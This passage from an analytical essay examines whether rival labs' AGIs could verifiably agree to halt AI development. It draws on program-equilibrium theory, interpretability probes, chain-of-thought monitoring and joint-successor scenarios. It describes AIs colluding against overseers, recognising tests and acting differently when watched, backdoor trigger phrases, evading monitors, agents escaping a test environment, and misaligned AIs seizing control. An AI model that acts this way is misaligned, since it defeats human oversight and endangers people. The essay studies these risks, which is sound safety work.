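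A lab could make the same kind of mistake with a program that controlled its part of a halt. To guard against such errors, Duclaux and colleagues wrote their results in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The work took about two months, and AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of its roughly 159,000 lines. Readers don't have to trust the agents, because the checker rejects any step that doesn't follow. If today's AI agents can write proofs like these, AGIs could probably write the proofs that a halt between programs would need.

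Duclaux and colleagues treat this kind of cooperation mainly as a danger. Many safety methods rely on one AI checking another, and programs that can prove things about each other could also collude against the people overseeing them.

### Cooperating by simulation

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, fixed the simple idea of running the other program and copying its move. With a small probability *e*, his program chooses to halt without running the other program. Otherwise, it runs the other program to see what move that program makes against it, and makes the same move.

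When two such programs meet, each may run the other, which may run the first again, but the chain has a chance *e* of ending at every level. The program at the last level halts without running the other, the one above it copies that move, and so on back to the top, so both programs always halt. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

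A rival does best against the simulating program by always halting. Under the payoffs used here, a lab gains 3 when the other side halts and loses 1 when it halts itself. If the rival halts with probability *q*, the simulating program halts with probability *e* + (1 − *e*)*q*, so the rival's average payoff is 3[*e* + (1 − *e*)*q*] − *q*, or 3*e* + *q*(2 − 3*e*). As long as *e* is below 2/3, this payoff rises with *q* and reaches its maximum of 2 when the rival always halts. With *e* at 5%, a rival that always races averages 0.15.

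Unlike FairBot, the simulating program sometimes halts while its rival races. Against a program that always races, it loses *e* on average, or 0.05 in this example. A smaller *e* reduces the loss but makes the chain of simulations longer. The average number of simulations is (1 − *e*)/*e*, which is 19 when *e* is 5% and 99 when it is 1%. That takes little computing power for a program of a few lines, but it could take a lot if each simulation meant running an entire AGI.

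The advantage of simulation is that it doesn't require a proof of how the other program will behave. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that it may be impossible to prove what a large neural network will do, but another program can still run it. However, the method requires the rival to behave the same way in a simulation as in reality. In the formal model, the rival can't tell the difference, but an AGI that could might halt in the simulation and race outside it.

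### More than two parties

A halt would need several labs and at least two states, which is a problem for simulation. With three players, each program would have to simulate two others, and each of those would have to simulate two more. On average, every simulation starts 2 − 2*e* new ones. If *e* is below one half, this average is more than one, and the simulations can multiply without end.

Each program could instead simulate one rival chosen at random, but then it might blame the wrong one. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with three players who get 6 each if all cooperate. If player 2 alone defects, it gets 11. The other two can reduce this to 5 if player 3 also defects and player 1 punishes player 2. But if player 1 simulates only player 2 and sees it defect, player 1 can't tell whether player 2 defected first or was responding to a defection by player 3. If player 1 punishes player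 3 by mistake, player 2 still gets 11.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines which round of an imaginary repeated game each program is in. A program in the first round moves without simulating anyone. A program in a later round simulates everyone in the earlier rounds, and since every simulation goes back at least one round, the process must end. The programs can then identify who defected first and respond to that player.

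With shared random numbers, simulation can sustain any outcome that gives every player more than the others could limit it to. Without them, it can't sustain some outcomes that other program equilibria can, and exactly which outcomes it can sustain is an open question. Cooper and colleagues show that a joint halt would still be possible without shared random numbers if the effect of each player's choice on everyone's payoffs didn't depend on what the others chose. The payoffs in the two-lab example meet this condition. But if one racer is enough to cause a catastrophe and a second adds little danger, the effect of each lab's choice depends on whether the other races. Labs relying on simulation to halt would therefore be safer with a shared source of random numbers.

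### Many stable outcomes

Readable programs make a joint halt stable, but they also stabilise many other outcomes. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for program games, which says that a program equilibrium can produce any outcome the players could reach by their separate choices, as long as each player gets at least the minimum payoff the others could hold it to. In the race, that minimum is 0, because a lab whose rival is sure to race can race too.

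Oesterheld gave Filan the example of a deal in which one player always cooperates and the other does so only 60% of the time. In the race, if B always halts and A halts 60% of the time, A gets 2.4 on average and B gets 0.8. B accepts this because A's program races against any program except the agreed one, so B would get 0 if it switched. The deal would be stable even if A halted only a third of the time, though B would then get no more than from mutual racing. Real labs wouldn't decide at random whether to halt, but they could agree on terms that let one side continue more of its research than the other.

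If the programs could punish each other with something worse than racing, such as sabotage, the minimum would be lower, and even worse deals could be stable. Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium, because if either side submits a program that always races, whatever it reads, the other can't get more than 0 with any program.

But mutual racing is a weaker equilibrium here than in the ordinary game. There, a lab that switches from racing to halting while its rival races loses a point. A lab that replaces its always-racing program with DupocBot loses nothing, because DupocBot also races if its rival does. So the lab can switch without trusting its rival. In the earlier model, a side that put the chance of catastrophe at one in four needed more than 43% confidence that its rival would halt. It would need no such confidence to adopt DupocBot, provided both sides can really read each other's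 code.

The results of Duclaux and colleagues support this. They compared eight programs using the same payoffs, and assumed an unfavourable answer to the unsolved problem about proof length. Against seven of the eight, DupocBot does at least as well as a program that always races. Against the eighth, which always halts, DupocBot gets 2 and the racing program gets 3, but DupocBot does better there too if any race carries more than a one in eight chance of catastrophe. Somebody could write a program that rewarded unconditional racers, and DupocBot would not be the best choice against it, but a lab has little reason to expect such a rival.

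Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations of the eight programs to see which equilibrium might emerge. They matched programs at random, and those with above-average payoffs became more common. Every population ended in full cooperation, although mutual racing was also an equilibrium. The share of populations that ended in full cooperation was 97.5% with a set of ten programs, and 95.9% with the original eight under the opposite assumption about proof length.

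These simulations suggest that mutual racing would be hard to sustain among players who could learn from many rounds. But the few labs and states involved may have to choose only once. A president who thought the danger was a hoax might still insist on a program that always raced, and two sides that both wanted a halt might submit programs that demanded different terms. Barasz and colleagues note that when there are several good outcomes, programs like FairBot turn the game into a bargaining problem without solving it.

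### Whether human institutions could do the same

Critch and colleagues intended their theory for human institutions as well as software. One company can read another's bylaws, and other states can partly predict a government's actions from its constitution and laws. Critch and colleagues imagine two institutions that each have a policy of cooperating once they know that the other will. Representatives of each institution inspect the other's policies, culture and staff, and then both institutions sign a statement predicting that they will cooperate. Once each has read the statement and the inspection records, its policy requires it to cooperate, so the prediction comes true without a contract or anyone to enforce it.

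The outside evaluators that Amodei proposed could supply the inspection records. The labs would also need a firm policy of halting once they knew their rivals would halt. But written policies are a poor guide to what a lab or government will do, because its leaders can reinterpret, ignore or replace them. Barasz and colleagues doubt that their theorems apply straightforwardly to governments and corporations.

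An AGI's code could determine its behaviour much more tightly, at least until someone changed it. Even so, Barasz and colleagues answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether their results mean that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate. They point out that their model assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of source code and may require impossibly long computations.

The deciding program doesn't have to be an AGI either. DupocBot is only a few lines long, apart from its proof checker, and two labs run entirely by humans could each submit one. The program would also need enough control over the lab's chips and research that its decision to halt would stop the work.

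## From readable programs to neural networks

The programs in these results are a few lines long, and anyone who reads one can see the rule it follows. But the first AGIs will probably be large neural networks. A neural network's behavior depends on its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts until the system performs well. A lab could give its rival an exact copy of the weights, and the rival still wouldn't know when the AGI would halt, because no line of code contains that rule.

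Sceptics say that two AIs reading each other's weights would be like two people trying to build trust by looking at each other's brain scans. Even perfectly accurate scans wouldn't show whether either person meant to keep a promise. If the sceptics are right, AGIs would have no great advantage over humans until somebody found a much better way to interpret neural networks.

A halt has to come before superintelligence, so the AGIs that arrange it would be about as good at interpreting neural networks as the best human experts, who can't yet do it well. Optimists argue that capable enough AIs would see what they stood to gain from cooperating and would solve any problem in the way, including how to interpret networks. That may be true of a superintelligence, but nobody knows whether AGIs could do it by working faster and in greater numbers than human experts.

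The comparison with brain scans is too pessimistic in one way, though, because people and AIs can test a neural network in ways that nobody can test a person. They can copy the network and run the copy through a thousand situations, or alter one pattern inside it and see what changes. Many AI systems also write out their reasoning before they act, and rival systems may have had similar training. None of this evidence is proof, but a halt may be possible without proof.

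### Running copies of the rival

Suppose lab A lets lab B's AGI run a copy of A's AGI. B's AGI could place the copy in many simulated situations where breaking a halt would be advantageous and count how often it does so, which no one could do with a human negotiator. If the copy keeps the halt in all of 3,000 independent tests, B can be 95% confident that it would break the halt in fewer than about one in a thousand such situations.

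But the figure applies only to situations like the ones in the tests. A could train its AGI to keep the halt until it received a secret phrase, and B could test it for years without guessing the phrase. Duclaux and colleagues proved more generally that if each side can always replace its program with one that acts differently but looks the same to the rival, the only stable pairs of programs lead to the same result as the ordinary game. In the race, this means both sides race.

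An AGI wouldn't need a secret phrase if it could recognise a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 language models 746 records of AI conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. Given one record of each kind, the weakest models would pick out the test 76% of the time and the best 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each company's series, the newest model did best.

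Some models also write that they suspect they are being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the rate of such remarks by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during its training. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to judge whether one leading model was misaligned, because the model remarked on the tests so often that the results were unreliable.

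A model can recognise a test without acting on that knowledge. Sheshadri and colleagues (2025), cited in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), compared how 25 models responded to requests when they had reason to think they were being observed and when they did not. Only five models' compliance rates differed by more than 1%. That is reassuring about those models, but a model with no stake in the outcome has little reason to behave differently when observed, while an AGI that wanted to resume development would have a reason.

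Even so, B's tests only need to be realistic enough to keep A's AGI unsure whether it is being tested. Suppose the AGI sees an opportunity to break the halt and thinks it is real with probability *r*. Under the payoffs used earlier, A gets 3 from breaking the halt if the opportunity is real. If it is a test, B calls off the halt, both sides race and A gets 0. Keeping the halt gives A 2 in either case. The AGI therefore gains by breaking the halt only if 3*r* is greater than 2, so it must be more than about 67% sure that the opportunity is real.

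Keeping a capable AGI that unsure could be difficult, because a real opportunity would involve working data centres and months of consistent records, and the AGI could look for details that a simulation gets wrong. B would also have to contain the copy during testing, and OpenAI's agents showed in July that a test environment can fail to do that.

### Looking inside the network

Interpretability researchers study what a network's internal activity represents. One common tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier they train to detect one thing from that activity. For all six models in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, a linear probe given one test prompt and one real prompt could identify the test more than 70% of the time. The models' internal activity therefore differed between test and real prompts, whether or not the models mentioned it.

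Researchers can also change the activity. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which strengthening or removing signals linked to test awareness changed models' safety-related behavior. An inspector could suppress those signals in a rival's AGI and check whether it still kept the halt. If the inspector had found all the relevant signals, this would make it much harder for an AGI to behave well only when observed.

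However, a probe detects only what someone has trained it to detect. To build one that detects an intention to break a halt, researchers would need examples of AGIs with that intention. They could deliberately train some AGIs to cheat, but a probe that worked on these might miss an AGI that had arrived at the same plan in another way. A lab that knew about the probe could also train its AGI until the probe stopped reacting. DupocBot requires a proof, while a probe gives only a statistical hint about one property. Using a probe also requires access to the weights, which labs would hesitate to show a rival for security reasons.

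Better interpretability could make a halt easier to arrange but also less necessary. A tool that reliably read the goals of a rival's AGI could also read those of a lab's own AGI, which is a large part of what alignment requires. AGIs might therefore become able to trust each other only shortly before their makers could align the next systems. That interval could still be long enough for a halt to be useful, since a lab might be able to read a goal without knowing how to instil a better one, and methods that work on AGIs might fail on a superintelligence.

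### Reading the rival's reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. People and other AIs can read these steps. OpenAI has a system that monitors them, but it wasn't running when the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI has said the system would probably have caught the agents.

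Davies and Bearman list five conditions for this kind of monitoring to work. The model must need written reasoning for difficult tasks, and the text must be in readable language. The text must match the computation that produced the decision. The monitor must detect harmful plans when they appear, and the text must reveal something that the model's actions alone would not. An AGI that planned to break a halt could go undetected if any of these conditions failed.

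Leading models are already becoming less dependent on written reasoning. In September 2026 OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" in GPT-6 Astra, which can do many more tasks than earlier models without writing out any reasoning steps. Google DeepMind said Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its past models, though its reasoning was still legible and informative. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models.

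Press reports linked the change in Astra to a looped design, in which a network passes its internal results through the same layers several times and so does more of its thinking without text. OpenAI has not fully confirmed this. The design matters because models struggle to evade a monitor when they need to write their reasoning down, as Emmons and colleagues found in 2025. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) cites that finding and a September 2026 post, which found that deep recurrent models, which reuse their layers in a similar way, were less robustly monitorable than ordinary models in one setting.

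Training can also make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence of its intentions. If developers penalise a model for writing about bad intentions, it may learn to hide them without changing its behaviour. A lab that expected rivals to read its AGI's reasoning would be tempted to train the AGI to sound cooperative.

Rivals usually can't see the full text of a model's reasoning. In May 2026, OpenAI gave users only summaries of its models' reasoning, and Anthropic's most capable models left theirs out by default, according to *Beyond Training* (2026). Davies and Bearman point out that other developers could train their own models on the full text, which is one reason to keep it private. Labs that shared their AGIs' reasoning with one another might therefore help a rival catch up before they had agreed on a halt.

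### Cooperating with a similar system

B might not need to read A's AGI if it knew that the two AGIs made decisions in much the same way. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2023) studies programs that see only one number, which measures how much they differ, and that cooperate if it is low enough. One reason for this approach is that reading each other in full is awkward for neural networks. At least one of the two would have to take in a network as large as itself, and most successful networks are far larger than their inputs.

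In a simple example, each lab chooses a threshold, and its program halts if the difference it observes is no higher than that threshold. The observed difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program. If both labs choose 1, there is no gap, so the observed difference never exceeds 1 and both programs always halt. With the payoffs used here, each lab then gets 2.

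Suppose A lowers its threshold to 0.9, hoping to race sometimes while B halts. The gap is now 0.1, so A's program halts 80% of the time and B's halts 90% of the time. A gets 3 × 0.9 − 0.8 = 1.9 on average, which is less than before. A would also lose by choosing any other threshold, so the joint halt is an equilibrium.

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, with a suitable measure of difference, one number can support every outcome that full access to code can. This number can also make choosing among those outcomes easier. If the game is symmetric, the effect of each side's choice doesn't depend on what the other does, and the measure meets a few reasonable conditions, the best equilibria give both sides the same payoff. That would exclude the lopsided deals that are possible between programs with full access. But the game is not symmetric when labs or states have unequal chances of winning.

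Oesterheld and colleagues also trained pairs of small neural networks on a more complex prisoner's dilemma. When the networks took turns learning the best reply to each other, all 26 runs ended at or near mutual defection. In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against both copies of itself and random networks. Twenty-six of these runs ended in partial cooperation. Average payoffs over the 28 runs were a little more than halfway from mutual defection to full cooperation, because the networks partly unlearned cooperation as they adapted to each other.

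Rival AGIs may be quite similar, since labs use overlapping data and methods. But humans also have a lot in common, and they still betray one another. Two AGIs could agree on physics and ethics but differ on whether to obey an order to resume development, so a measure of similarity is useful for a halt only if it captures that difference.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine language models play a one-off prisoner's dilemma after seeing a score, from 0% to 100%, for how similar they were to the other player. When similarity wasn't mentioned, eight of the nine defected almost every time. With a score, six always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at a score of 80%, but its cooperation rate fell back to 0%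 as the score rose further.

The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated largely out of self-interest. In the race, suppose A considers switching from halting to racing and thinks B would do the same with probability *b*. Racing is then worth 3(1 − *b*) to A. If *b* is above one third, that is less than the 2 A gets from a joint halt.

Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. It is sound under evidential decision theory, because A's choice is evidence of what B will choose, but not under causal decision theory, because A's choice doesn't affect B's. Oesterheld and colleagues avoid the dispute by looking at the choice from the labs' point of view. A lab that changes its program also changes the number that the rival's program receives, so it has an ordinary causal reason to keep the two programs alike.

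Current models are poor judges of how similar they are to each other. Kundu and colleagues told five models that a similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Only two treated it as noise, and even these sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. On a difficult exam, models that read each other's answers and reasoning rated themselves much more alike than their answers were. A rival could exploit such a model with a falsely high score. Cooperation was also much harder with more than two players, and a halt would involve several.

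### Cooperation under partial transparency

Tests, probes, written reasoning and similarity give each side only some information about how the other decides. Duclaux and colleagues call this partial transparency and extend program games to cover it. In their model, a program receives a belief instead of its rival's code. The belief is a list of the programs the rival might have submitted, with a probability for each. It depends on the rival's actual program but may not identify it.

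A version of DupocBot for this setting looks for a proof that each program on the list would cooperate with it. It adds up the probabilities of the programs for which it finds a proof, and halts if the total reaches a set level, called its caution. Suppose the probabilities are 60% for another DupocBot, 25% for a program that always halts and 15% for one that always races. The first two add up to 85%, so it halts if its caution is 80% and races if its caution is 90%. With a caution of 80%, it no longer has DupocBot's protection against exploitation, because it halts and loses a point if the rival is in fact the program that always races.

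The experiments used the same eight programs as before, adapted in this way. Duclaux and colleagues varied how much the beliefs revealed about the rival. They used two kinds of belief, one that tended to confuse the rival with programs that act like it and one that tended to confuse it with programs with similar code. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the rival's identity that the evidence removes on average. At 0 the evidence reveals nothing, and at 1 it identifies the rival exactly.

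They worked out the equilibria for each level of transparency and caution. They also reran their population simulations, which use replicator dynamics. When beliefs were based on behaviour and caution was 0.8, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium too, and every simulated population reached it. The other levels of caution had similar thresholds.

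| Caution | Transparency needed, beliefs based on behaviour | Transparency needed, beliefs based on code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Above these thresholds, every population ended in full cooperation, although mutual defection was still an equilibrium. Below them, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges where they kept cycling and both sides cooperated about 20% of the time. These figures assume an unfavourable answer to the unsolved problem about proof length. With a favourable answer, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no single threshold. At the higher levels of caution, cooperation also appeared in some separate ranges of low transparency, but not between them.

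The experiments show that programs can cooperate without complete knowledge of each other, and that more cautious programs need more transparency. They don't show how much transparency two AGIs would need. A figure such as 0.48 measures how well a program can tell which of eight known programs it faces, and nobody could list all the AGIs a rival might build.

The model also leaves out deception. A fixed rule derives beliefs about a rival from the rival's actual program, so a lab can't manufacture misleading evidence. When beliefs are based on behaviour, the most likely mistake is to confuse two programs that act alike, which often does little harm. But the dangerous mistake with AGIs is to confuse an honest one with one that passes every test and later breaks the halt.

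Cooperation in these experiments also relied on DupocBot, a program that works by proving what its rival will do. With full transparency, both players used it with a probability of at least one in nine in every fully cooperative equilibrium. Nobody knows how to build such a program as a large neural network, and no one can yet prove what an AGI will do. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge the gap between their toy programs and large networks, and expect interpretability to help close it.

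### AGIs that make themselves readable

Even if AGIs start out hard to read, they might be able to redesign themselves so that a rival could follow how they make decisions. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes early work on a modest version of this, further training meant to make chains of thought easier to monitor. A more ambitious redesign might move an AGI's rules about the halt out of its weights and into ordinary code.

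Readability could limit capability, however. A model that has to put its reasoning into words can pass along much less information at each step than one that reasons in its internal activity. Davies and Bearman warn that removing this limit could significantly increase efficiency and capability. They also note that a developer may be unwilling to accept the drawbacks of readable reasoning unless its competitors do too. OpenAI released Astra even though it had reported the decline in monitorability. Labs might therefore need a smaller agreement to keep their systems readable before their AGIs could negotiate a halt.

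That drawback would matter less during a halt, when nobody would be trying to build more capable systems, though labs would still compete for customers. The harder problem is that an AGI that can't pass its goals on to a successor may also be unable to pass them on to a readable version of itself. This would be easier in one respect, because the readable version wouldn't need to be more capable than the original, and the original could test it. But if the readable version's goals differed slightly, the AGI would have shown its rival a system that no longer represented it.

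A lab could avoid this by leaving its AGI as it is and giving a small, readable program the power to stop the AGI's work. The program wouldn't need to be good at research, so its simplicity would be only a small disadvantage. It would have to be secure against the AGI, though, because a rival gains nothing from reading rules that the AGI can get around.

Humans could do much of this too, using AI to test, probe and monitor a rival's systems. AGIs' distinctive advantage is that a rival can copy and examine the decision-maker itself, which nobody can do with a chief executive or a president. How much that helps depends on whether the AGI actually makes the decisions.

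## Binding agreements through merged goals or a joint successor

Even if lab B could read lab A's AGI perfectly, it would learn only what that AGI would do today. A could retrain or replace the AGI next week, and a halt may have to last for years. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), an actor commits to a course of action by ensuring that it can't abandon it or would lose something by doing so. B needs a verifiable commitment, which is a promise B can confirm is binding before relying on it.

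### Why secret revocation ruins a promise

In the original prisoner's dilemma, A gains a point if it shows B a program that keeps the halt and then secretly swaps it for one that races. B can work this out, so both sides race and get 0. If A had been unable to swap programs, it would have got 2.

If A fears a catastrophe enough, it doesn't want to swap, but new research or a new chief executive could lower its estimate of the risk from one in four to one in twenty. Racing alone would then be worth 2.6 to A instead of 1, and A would regret its promise. B can't rule this out in advance.

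Agreeing on all the facts doesn't remove the problem. Suppose two countries both know that the stronger would win a war 90% of the time, and that a war would cost each of them $1 trillion. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die with the same odds. But if the stronger country lost the roll, it could attack anyway. That would raise the weaker country's overall chance of defeat to 99%, so it has no reason to agree to the roll.

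The commitment devices available for today's AI agents are too weak to enforce a halt. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) recommends smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that can transfer money automatically when certain conditions hold. A smart contract could impose a fine for breaking a halt, but the fine would have to exceed the value of reaching superintelligence first. A developer could also change an agent's weights so that it always took a promised action, but the agent's user could still shut it down.

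States could write their promises into a model specification, the document that sets out how an AI system should behave. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers doing this with promises to respect other countries' sovereignty, but warns that current training methods sometimes fail to produce the behaviour developers intend. More ambitiously, the AGIs could merge their goals or hand over to a successor they had built together. Either approach would leave no separate parties to break the promise.

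### Merging goals

The computer engineer Wei Dai has argued that AIs will probably coordinate at much lower cost, and on a larger scale, than humans can. His main example is a merger of their utility functions. A utility function gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. If A's AGI has the function U1 and B's has U2, the merged agent could maximise

*a*U1 + (1 − *a*)U2,

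where *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight A's goals get. The merged agent would have no partner to betray, and Dai concluded that AIs able to merge in this way wouldn't need laws to keep the peace among themselves.

The table applies the formula to the original payoffs, with two different weights.

| Outcome | Value to A | Value to B | Merged value, *a* = 0.5 | Merged value, *a* = 0.8 |
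|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both halt | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A races alone | 3 | −1 | 1 | 2.2 |
| B races alone | −1 | 3 | 1 | −0.2 |
| Both race | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With equal weights, the merged agent halts both labs' work, even though each lab would have raced on its own. It does the same for any weight on A's goals between 0.25 and 0.75. At a weight of 0.8, it stops B and lets A race. If both sides estimate the risk from any race at more than one in eight, a joint halt is the best outcome for each of them, so the merged agent halts both labs at any weight.

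The AGIs would have to bargain over *a*. They would also have to agree on units, because doubling every number in U1 doubles the weight the merged agent gives A's goals.

A weighted sum can also produce extreme results. Suppose the merged agent has 100 data centres to divide, and each is worth one point to whichever side gets it. If *a* is 0.51, the agent gives all 100 to A. The two AGIs could draw the weight at random from an agreed range, which would give each a fair chance of getting the data centres, but one of them would still end up with nothing.

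### Objections to merging

The first AGIs may have no utility function that anyone can separate from the rest of their neural networks. Dai answers that AIs could merge without writing their goals down, by isolating the parts of their networks that encode those goals and building a system that optimises a weighted average of the outputs. If some AIs couldn't do this, he expects AIs with separable goals to outcompete them, because AIs with separable goals could merge.

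That might happen in the long run. But the AGIs that would have to arrange a halt are the first ones the labs build, and a halt would slow the competition that is supposed to favour separable designs. In *AI 2027 Response*, Gatlen estimates a roughly 90% chance that even a superintelligence would need more than a year to extract its values and transplant them accurately. He says his probabilities are intuitive guesses.

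Critics of Dai's argument also expect the ability to coordinate to grow gradually. Human cooperation has increased over the past few centuries, and AIs may continue that trend without a sudden jump. If so, the AGIs that would have to arrange a halt would be only somewhat better at coordinating than humans, because they would be only about as capable as human experts.

AIs could even find it harder than humans to keep agreements. Governments can punish people partly because people have bodies and can't easily hide. Software can copy itself, and a copy that stayed out of the merger could keep pursuing the old goals. AIs may also differ from one another more than people do, which would make them harder to predict.

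Dai has a more general reply that doesn't depend on utility functions. Evolution has produced only a small part of the range of possible minds. AI designers can search much more of it, and he thinks they are bound to find minds that coordinate far better than humans. He argues that designers will want such minds because coordination is a competitive advantage.

The reply makes it plausible that AIs will eventually coordinate very well, but it doesn't show that the first AGIs will. A lab in a race has little reason to look for an AGI willing to merge with a rival's. Labs also want their AGIs to be corrigible (open to correction and shutdown), and Dai thinks this would prevent them from merging with an AI that isn't corrigible in the same way.

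### When the parties disagree about the facts

A fixed weighted sum works well only if the two sides hold the same beliefs. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) studied two parties who hold different beliefs about the world and build one machine to act for both. He asked which policies are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other.

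In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this policy, which amounts to a bet on the colour. Critch proved that no robot that gives fixed weights to Alice's and Bob's preferences can carry it out.

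A Pareto optimal machine has to change the weights as it learns. It multiplies each party's starting weight by the probability that party assigned to what the machine has since observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, the products are 0.5 × 0.9 for Alice and 0.5 × 0.1 for Bob, so Alice now has 90% of the total. The machine also uses each party's own beliefs to judge how well an action would serve that party. The parties are in effect betting their future influence on their predictions. If they share beliefs, their relative weights never change, and Critch's rule reduces to the ordinary weighted sum.

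This could undo a halt. Suppose A and B merge their AGIs with equal weights. B is 90% sure that a new alignment method will pass an important test, and A is 90% sure that it will fail. The method passes, so B's weight rises to 0.9. Suppose B now puts the risk from a race at one in twenty, while A still puts it at one in four. By the earlier figures, racing alone is worth 2.6 to B, and halting alone is worth −2 to A. The merged agent values letting B race alone at 0.9 × 2.6 − 0.1 × 2 = 2.14, and a joint halt at 2, so it ends the halt, as the bargain requires.

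AGIs that wanted the halt to last would have to make it a fixed rule that the weights couldn't override. Each would then be giving up a bet it expected to win.

Critch assumes that each party knows what the other believes and that they still disagree. If B has seen evidence that A hasn't, A would do better to ask for the evidence than to bet against B. Either side might also misreport its beliefs to gain influence. Pareto optimality also rules out very little. A machine that served only A would be Pareto optimal, though B would never agree to build it.

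### Building a joint successor

The AGIs could leave their own goals as they are and build a new system to carry out their agreement. This joint successor might pursue a mixture of their goals, or it might only enforce a treaty. In the usual proposal, the AGIs bargain over a design, build the successor in a place both can watch, gradually transfer their resources to it, and then shut themselves down. A party could try to cheat at any of these steps.

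While bargaining, an AGI could exaggerate its strength to get a better deal, or drag out the talks while it grew stronger. If it claimed a secret advantage, the other side could promise it a larger share if the claim passed an agreed check. But some advantages disappear once a rival knows about them, and an AGI might prefer to keep such an advantage secret and fight.

An AGI could gain much more by cheating while the successor is being built. If A's AGI can secretly make the successor loyal to itself, it stands to gain everything that B later hands over. Joint inspection guards against this only if both sides understand what they are inspecting, and a lead of a few months could leave the weaker AGI unable to check the stronger one's work. Gatlen compares this to the used car market, where buyers who can't spot a bad car pay less for every car. The weaker AGI would ask for better terms to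 make up for its uncertainty, and the stronger one might refuse.

The transfer is safer, as long as the successor is honest. AI 2027, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project about how superintelligence might arrive, considers a side that defects when the transfer is 30% complete. Suppose each side started with 100 data centres, and strength in a conflict depends on how many a side controls. The defector has 70 left and faces 130, made up of its rival's 100 and the 30 of its own that already run the successor. It would have done better to attack before the transfer began, when the sides were equal.

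If the joint successor were secretly loyal to A, A would instead control its own 100 data centres and 30 of B's, while B would have only 70 left. The gradual transfer therefore protects B only if the inspection during construction was good enough to detect such a loyalty.

At shutdown, a party could keep a secret copy of its AGI. The copy could do little without many chips, but it would take up little space and someone could restart it later. *AI 2027* assumes that both sides might hide data centres, and that the successor would hunt for them once it ran most of each country's infrastructure. The AGIs would have less reason to cheat at this stage if their labs stored them under joint guard instead of deleting them.

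Gatlen suggests a simpler deal for two AIs on the brink of conflict. Suppose a fight would destroy both half the time, and otherwise the stronger would win four times out of five. The stronger AI then has a 40% chance of taking control and the weaker has 10%. If they instead held a lottery with the same four-to-one odds and deleted the loser, their chances would double to 80% and 20%. But each would need proof that the other would delete itself if it lost, and there is no stronger party to enforce the result. The lottery also wouldn't produce a halt, because the winner could carry on developing AI with no rival left.

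### Consensus-1

In two scenarios from the AI Futures Project, rival AIs build a joint successor called Consensus-1. In one ending of *AI 2027*, the United States and China keep racing, and each comes to depend on a superintelligence that doesn't share its makers' goals. After a military build-up, the two AIs propose that both countries replace them with Consensus-1, which they would design together to promote everyone's flourishing. The countries install new chips under international monitoring. Inspectors can confirm which system is running on them, but nobody can tell what its goals are. Consensus-1 serves the two AIs that designed it, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

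In the AI Futures Project's scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a misaligned American AI, Agent-4, lets Chinese hackers steal it and joins forces with a misaligned Chinese AI. At first they cooperate without a joint successor, because neither can seize power without the other. They later make a deal with a third AI, Elara-3, which is loyal to the United States. The three design a joint successor, Consensus-1, to enforce both a public arms control treaty and a secret agreement that gives the two misaligned AIs three quarters of outer space.

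The chips for Consensus-1 take most of a year to make. Until they are ready, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the high-speed cables between the remaining chips so nobody can train a new model. Inspectors from several countries watch the sites that stay open. So even in this story, people enforce the halt by physical means during its most dangerous months. Once Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips, a speed limit replaces the ban on AI progress.

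Both scenarios assume that the AIs can give a successor the goals they choose. *AI 2027* acknowledges that this is impossible today but says it would be easy once people can align a superintelligence, because a method for aligning one to its developer's instructions would also work for a treaty. However, by the time rivals could align Consensus-1, they could probably align other stronger systems too, and would have lost their main reason to halt.

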